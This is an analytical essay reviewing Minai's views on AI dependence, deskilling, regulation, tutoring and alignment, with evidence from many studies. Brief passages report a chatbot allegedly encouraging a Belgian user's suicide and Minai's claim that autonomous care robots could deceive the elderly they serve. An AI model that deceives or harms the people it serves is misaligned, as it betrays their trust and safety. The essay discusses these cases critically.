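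A month later, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), which refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain basic problems. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which they simplified and strengthened. People still had work to do, but most mathematicians would have thought a different part of the work was safest from automation.

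Mathematics suits AI because a computer can check a proof, but most sciences need experiments, and some need judgement about which questions matter. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) describes a system built by Jason Furman, a former chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, that wrote a 65-page economics paper in about six hours. Furman thought the paper wasn't good enough for a mid-level journal, but he also thinks ten people with AI could do much of the analytical work of a council that had about 35 staff in his time. Offices might therefore need fewer economists even if AI can't yet replace a good one.

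### Control over indispensable AI

Ownership of AI matters more if AI does more of the work. Minai argues that once people can't do without AI, the few companies and countries that supply it will have unusual control over everyone else. They could raise the price, change what the system will do or cut a customer off. In July 2024 OpenAI blocked developers in China from its programming interface, and Chinese companies rushed to offer replacements. The episode shows the power he had in mind, but also that customers can escape it if they have another supplier.

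Most businesses do not yet depend on AI. The US Census Bureau estimates that about 20% of firms use it, according to SIEPR, although in household surveys more than 40% of workers say they do. His and his colleagues' company had gone much further, with AI writing about 90% of its pull requests by April 2026. The company could hardly have given up AI, but it could change suppliers, and it had replaced its first AI coding tool, Cursor, with Anthropic's Claude Code. This freedom to switch is limited, however, because Cursor can also run Anthropic's models.

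The same tools make surveillance easier. The company's logs showed how many lines AI had written for each developer each month, and how much the developer had spent on it. He and colleagues used anonymised records for research, but an employer could use such figures to decide whom to dismiss. Chatbot companies hold more personal records. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case. The order lasted for months and mostly affected people who had nothing to do with the case.

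### The cloud and Zootopia models

Minai describes two ways the AI industry could develop. In the cloud model, a few companies run very large AI systems and everyone else connects to them. In the Zootopia model, many companies and individuals run their own AI. The name recalls the Disney film about a city of many animal species.

A company that runs its model in the cloud can correct a fault for all its users at once and watch for misuse, and a government has only a few companies to inspect. But a bad decision also reaches everyone at once, and users must trust the company with their questions. A person who runs her own model keeps her questions to herself, and no company can take the model away. But no one can recall it if it turns out to be dangerous. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open-weight model as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, and it would be just as available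 to a propagandist as to anyone else.

A world of many AIs would also be harder to predict, because the AIs would react to one another. Something like this happened on 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered in about half an hour. Many firms' automated trading programs made the fall worse, though none had planned a crash.

In 2023 Minai thought it would be clear in about five years, or around 2028, which model prevails. Spending commitments favour the cloud: by late October 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, but no hobbyist or ordinary company can spend anything close to it.

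The best commercial models have nonetheless stayed only some months ahead of open-weight ones, a short lead for such an enormous investment. The strongest open-weight models come from China, which complicates Minai's point about countries, because a government that wants independence from American companies may end up relying on Chinese developers for the next version. The largest open-weight models also need expensive hardware, so many users rent it from a cloud company. For now the cloud is ahead, though a large Zootopia runs partly on its machines. The two may coexist, in which case neither will have won in five years.

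### Four points of control

Minai proposes to regulate AI at four points: its input data, its output, the licensing of its providers, and access to it. How well this works depends heavily on which model prevails. The rules in the table are illustrations and do not come from Minai.

| Point of control | Possible rule | Cloud service | Downloaded model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data | No training on private medical records | An inspector can audit the company | Too late once the model is public |
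| Output | No instructions for making nerve gas | The company can filter answers | Users can remove the safeguards |
| Licensing | Only approved firms may offer AI medical advice | There are few firms to license | Anyone can run an unlicensed copy |
| Access | No unsupervised accounts for children | The company can check ages | Nobody checks |

He opposes regulating the size or design of models, and so disagrees with the Future of Life Institute, which in its letter set the limit at GPT-4 and asked governments to track large pools of computing power. The European Union has since adopted a rule based on size. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the number of operations is 6ND, where N is the number of connections in the network and D is the number of words or word parts in the training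 text. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion connections on 10 trillion word parts takes 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, while training it on twice as much text takes 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it.

It's hard to believe that this model becomes dangerous somewhere between the two. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, made a similar objection in 2024 when he vetoed a bill aimed at the largest models, arguing that smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. But a size limit has one large advantage over Minai's idea of controlling output, because an inspector can apply it before training begins, when there is no output to judge.

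Minai also doubts that anyone can guarantee alignment, the match between an AI system's goals and what people want, because nobody can fully predict a complex adaptive system. This makes his trust in output controls harder to defend, since the dangerous output may be one that nobody thought to test for.

Minai later suggested treating AI companies as utilities, like suppliers of water or electricity. This fits his worry about corporate power well, because a regulator can stop a utility from overcharging customers who have no alternative or cutting them off without good reason. It also fits licensing, but it is harder to reconcile with access control, which means turning some people away, because a utility normally has to serve everyone in its area on equal terms. Both could work together if everyone had a right to basic AI and only the riskiest abilities needed permission, much as anyone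 can buy electricity but not explosives.

Minai's opposition to design rules fits less well with his other proposals. Governments regulate how engineers build dams and nuclear reactors, and would be unlikely to license a reactor based on its output alone. Utility regulation is also meant for a small number of large suppliers. If it applied to thousands of small developers, it would overload them with paperwork and drive their customers to the big companies. The proposals therefore fit together reasonably well in a cloud world if Minai gives up some of his objection to design rules, but in Zootopia most of them would apply to no one.

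## Dependence on AI, education and human self-understanding

Regulators can't stop an AI company's customers from forgetting how to do things for themselves, even if they license the company or cap its prices. Minai discusses this kind of harm in *The Hazards of AI: Operational Risks* (late 2023), which sorts operational risks into five classes. He thinks one of them, psychological risk, gets too little attention. The University of Cincinnati's *Local news highlights UC's artificial intelligence programs* (2024) nevertheless calls him "a champion of AI" who has studied it for 35 years.

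Psychological harm is easy to overlook because there may be no accident to investigate. Anyone can check whether a court case cited by a chatbot exists, but a lawyer who is slowly getting worse at reading cases has no similar way to check, and she may be the last to notice. Researchers have begun to study such effects, but Lindauer (2026), in *To Offload or Not to Offload*, still called AI's capacity to absorb human thinking "truly under-explored".

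### Cognitive outsourcing

Minai traces cognitive outsourcing from calculators through GPS and search engines to language models. A calculator does the arithmetic, but its user decides what to multiply and why. GPS chooses the route, so the driver only has to choose a destination. A search engine finds facts, which the reader must still judge and combine. A language model can also judge and combine them and write up the result, so its user may contribute only the question.

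At each step, a person can do more with the machine than before, but less without it. Eventually the machine becomes necessary. Suppose a translator produces 2,500 words a day alone and 6,000 with AI. If competition lowers the price per word until translators using AI earn only what they used to, a translator who still works alone will earn 42% of her old income, even if she translates as well as ever.

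The middle step, where the person can do less alone, doesn't happen with every tool. Aimee Ellington (2003) pooled 54 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Calculators* and found that calculators did not hinder students' mathematical skills, even on tests that barred calculators. This is probably partly because schools kept teaching arithmetic by hand.

Experienced professionals may be less well protected. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied examinations done without AI at four Polish clinics, before and after the clinics introduced an AI tool that helps doctors spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the tool was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards, a fall of about a fifth. Doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI,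 so other changes at the clinics may have contributed. But the fall is what Minai's argument predicts, and it occurred among doctors who had already learned the skill.

Kirschner, in *Offloading?*, objects to calling such uses of AI "offloading". Someone who writes down the intermediate steps of a sum is offloading, because the paper spares her working memory while she does the reasoning, whereas someone who asks a model for the solution outsources the reasoning too. This distinction is better than one based on the age of the technology. A novelist who dictates a chapter to a language model and has it fix the punctuation is offloading, while a driver who follows GPS without looking at the map is outsourcing.

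### Language and electricity

Minai thinks that losing language tasks to machines differs in kind from depending on electricity, which few people regret. Measured by the harm that losing it would cause, electricity is the more dangerous dependence, since a month without power would leave a city without clean water or refrigerated medicine, while a month without chatbots would mainly disrupt office work.

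Language should be treated differently, though, because people need it to judge what they are getting. Anyone can see whether a lamp is on without understanding power stations, but someone who asks a model for the case against rent control has to follow the argument to know whether it is any good, and she may not be able to if she is out of practice at arguing. A supplier can also slant an argument, which it can't do with electricity, so this kind of dependence adds to the power of the few companies that Minai worries about.

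The same problem arises with arithmetic, since someone with no feel for numbers won't notice a misplaced decimal point on a calculator. Language matters in far more of life, but the difference is one of degree. People also delegate much more writing than speech. Most people in history could not write but still argued, bargained and told stories, so a society that drafts its emails by machine has not lost language. Minai's distinction holds best where people need a skill to check the machine's work, and has little force for a change-of-address letter.

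In early 2023 Minai also warned against ceding control to "sub-human" machines. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described a related problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation takes over routine work and leaves people to handle emergencies, for which they get less practice. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Investigators found that the pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude when speed readings fail.

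The term "sub-human" is now more outdated than the warning, because AI outperforms people at many of the tasks they give it. The problem Bainbridge described gets worse as machines improve. Operators stay in practice if a system fails once a week, but if it fails once in ten years, the person who has to take over may never have done the job.

### What happens when AI does the schoolwork

*Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, provides the clearest evidence that outsourcing can harm learning. The researchers assigned nearly a thousand mathematics students at a Turkish high school to three groups by class. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher explained a topic, students practised problems, and then they sat an exam without notes or computers. During practice, one group had only books and notes. The second also had GPT Base, a GPT-4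 chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. In the exam, students who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had used only books. The GPT Tutor group lost its advantage and did about as well as the books group. Many GPT Base students had asked for the answer during practice. They did not think they had learned less, which makes the loss hard for them to correct by themselves.

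GPT Base was also wrong about half the time. Newer models would make far fewer mistakes on school mathematics, but it is unclear whether this would help students learn. A student who copies correct answers has better examples to study but less reason to work anything out.

Adults learning a professional skill show a similar pattern. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, and on a quiz afterwards it averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. Some people in the AI group did well, mostly those who asked the assistant to explain concepts or questioned it about the code it had written. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who did well may have been more curious to begin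 with.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, is much better known but provides much weaker evidence. They had 54 people write short essays over three sessions, using either ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, and recorded their brains' electrical activity. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had trouble quoting from the essay they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. Activity in different parts of the brain was also least connected in the ChatGPT group.

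The University of Cape Town's *From Transcendence to Dependence* (2025) describes this result as "measurable cognitive strain", but weaker connections suggest that people were making less effort. That is to be expected while a machine does the work, and it isn't damage. A fourth session tested for a lasting effect by having ChatGPT users write without it. Their brain activity remained less connected than that of practised unaided writers, but only 18 people returned for this session, nine of them former ChatGPT users. The memory result is more convincing, and it fits Minai's worry about what people keep in their heads, since ChatGPT users remembered little even of essays written under their own names.

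*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 319 people who used AI at work and gave 936 examples of how they used it. People who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who had more confidence in their own ability reported more. The answers were self-reported at one point in time, so they don't establish the cause. Trust in AI may make people careless, or people may reasonably trust it with tasks that need little thought.

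The same caution applies to *Cognitive Debt*, an anonymous conference submission that brings together such findings. Its subtitle refers to evidence of "AI-induced thinking atrophy", but according to the abstract, AI use "correlates with" weaker critical thinking. Atrophy would mean that an ability had declined and stayed low after people stopped using AI. Of these studies of students and office workers, only Kosmyna's tested for that, in nine writers.

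### When AI tutoring helps

AI can also teach well. Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, taught 194 Harvard physics students one topic in class and another at home with an AI tutor, and reversed the order for half. The classes were good, with group problem-solving instead of a long lecture. The median student still learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and usually in less time. The test came straight after the lesson, so the study doesn't show how much the students remembered by the end of term.

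*AI Tutoring Can Safely and Effectively Support Students* (2025) reports a British trial of 165 secondary pupils by Google and the education company Eedi, in which an AI model drafted each message and a human tutor approved or changed it. When pupils moved on to a new topic, 66.2% of those with the AI solved their first problem, compared with 60.7% of those with a human tutor alone. The trial was small and Google was testing its own model. But solving a problem on a new topic is a sign of learning, unlike the practice scores in the Turkish study.

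In both trials, teachers or tutors controlled what the AI did. Much like GPT Tutor, the Harvard tutor gave one step at a time and had worked solutions to draw on. This counts against the idea that using AI for mental work must weaken the user. A student with a good tutor still does the reasoning, so in Kirschner's terms she hasn't outsourced it. Minai's argument applies much better to a student who only wants to get her homework done.

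### Education as a remedy

Minai considers education perhaps the most critical remedy for the risks of AI. He saw early how quickly students had taken up ChatGPT, because everyone in his class had used it. The University of Cincinnati's *AI in higher education* (2025) cites a later study by Copyleaks, in which almost 90% of students had used AI for academic purposes and 53% did so at least weekly. Copyleaks benefits from such figures because it sells plagiarism-detection software, but they are not far from what Minai found in his class.

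Teachers have been slower to adopt AI. The same article cites a report in which 61% of faculty had used AI in teaching, but 88% of those had used it only minimally or moderately, so about 7% of all faculty had used it extensively.

Minai puts a lot of weight on education but says little about what schools should teach. Universities have mostly added courses on AI. By 2024, for example, the University of Cincinnati had two master's degrees in AI and an associate degree in AI for the workforce, which Intel developed. These courses may help graduates find jobs, but students who learn to build a language model can still depend on one to write their essays.

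The experiments suggest that students benefit when they have to attempt a problem themselves and the AI gives hints, and that they need exams without AI to find out what they can do alone. They also need to know their subjects. In Lee and colleagues' study, the most confident workers reported checking AI more critically, and Minai's theory of creativity gives a second reason to remember facts that a machine could supply.

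This is hard to do in practice. Teachers had to prepare material for each problem in GPT Tutor, and any student with a phone can switch to a chatbot that just gives the answer. Minai's own account of dependence also raises a problem for his remedy. If employers come to require AI, students will reasonably want to practise with it, and schools will have to justify spending hours on skills that nobody pays for. They already do this with mental arithmetic and physical education, so it isn't hopeless, but it takes more than telling students about the risks.

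### The illusion of humanness

Minai uses the term "illusion of humanness" for people's tendency to see a human being in a machine that talks like one. This tendency is much older than ChatGPT. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by looking for key words and turning the user's statements into questions. If someone typed that she was unhappy, ELIZA might ask how long she had been unhappy. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months but still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. He later wrote that short exposure to the program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

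Minai also cites the death of a Belgian man in his thirties, which the newspaper *La Libre* reported in March 2023. He had become desperate about climate change and spent six weeks confiding in a chatbot, by coincidence also named Eliza, on an app called Chai. His widow said the chatbot had encouraged him to kill himself, and she believed he would still be alive without it. He was already in despair, so this one case can't establish whether he would have lived if he had never used the chatbot.

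Minai mistakenly identifies the model behind the chatbot as GPT-4. Chai's chatbot used a version of GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. OpenAI released GPT-4 only two weeks before the newspaper's report, after most or all of the six weeks had passed. The correction strengthens his argument, because GPT-J has about 6 billion connections, a small fraction of GPT-3's, so producing the illusion did not take one of the best models of its day.

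OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to use a chatbot daily for four weeks. Those who chose to spend more time with it ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. The researchers randomly assigned the style of chatbot but not the time people spent with it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it.

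People can also benefit from feeling that a machine understands them. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave a purpose-built therapy chatbot to about half of 210 adults with serious symptoms and put the rest on a waiting list. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51%, much more than on the waiting list. Users rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist. Staff monitored the conversations for signs of danger, a protection Chai's user did not have. The illusion of understanding may therefore matter less than who designed the chatbot and what it does when someone is in trouble.

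### Minai's later view of human and artificial minds

Minai ended the 2023 classification by promising a second part on "essential risks", those inherent in AI's nature. *Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025), an academic paper, addresses that subject, though he doesn't present it as the promised part. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means an agent that can exploit almost any situation in its environment on its own behalf. Most of it concerns how to design such agents, but it also bears on how people understand themselves and the machines they talk to.

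Minai starts from Thomas Nagel's essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), which argued that people can't imagine a bat's experience as the bat has it. Minai replies that people do at least understand why a bird flies away or a bee stings, because they also flee from danger and fight back. AGI agents would not share human biology or ageing, and they could copy their own minds, so he expects them to be much harder to understand than any animal. This makes the illusion of humanness more serious, because people can tell from a bat's strange appearance that its mind is different, but they can't tell this from a chatbot's fluent English.

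As a remedy, Minai wants developers to give agents animal-like drives and teach them values in stages, as parents teach children, until breaking those values becomes "mentally intolerable". He argues that current methods train a model on everything first and try to civilise it later, like an adult raised by wolves. His proposal is in some tension with his earlier warning. An agent with a conscience and familiar motives would be easier to predict, but people would be more inclined to treat it as a person and would find it harder to tell whether the resemblance was real or superficial.

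Even then, Minai expects only what he calls bounded alignment, in which an agent's behaviour is "almost always acceptable" to almost everyone it affects. This is roughly what people expect of one another. He argues that usefulness conflicts with obedience, because a robot that cares for the elderly needs the autonomy and imagination that would also let it deceive them. He overstates this when he says that even a robot waiter would need every ability on his list, since the list includes doing things that humans cannot do, and human waiters manage without that.

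The human standard may also be too low for machines in large numbers. Minai imagines millions or billions of small autonomous agents that consult large models in the cloud, as people consult the internet. If a billion agents each took 100 actions a day and only one action in a million was unacceptable, they would still take 100,000 unacceptable actions every day. Human societies live with a lot of bad behaviour too, but they have courts, and they know roughly what frightens or shames an offender. Minai's design is partly an attempt to give machines something similar.

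Other experts also expect AI to change people's sense of who they are. For *Being Human in 2035*, Janna Anderson and Lee Rainie of Elon University (2025) asked 301 technology experts how AI would affect 12 human traits. More expected harm than benefit for nine of the traits, including deep thinking, empathy, confidence in one's own abilities, and sense of identity and purpose. The exceptions were curiosity, decision-making and creativity. Half thought the overall changes would be about equally good and bad, while 23% expected mostly bad changes and 16% mostly good ones.

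Elon University chose whom to invite, and the experts chose whether to answer, so the percentages don't represent experts in general. They are also forecasts, and many of the experts had presumably read the same alarming articles as the public. Still, the experts share Minai's fear about deep thinking but reject his fear about creativity. In his theory, deep thinking and creativity go together because both draw on what a person remembers. On creativity, the experts may have been judging what people will produce with AI's help, which Minai also expects to increase.
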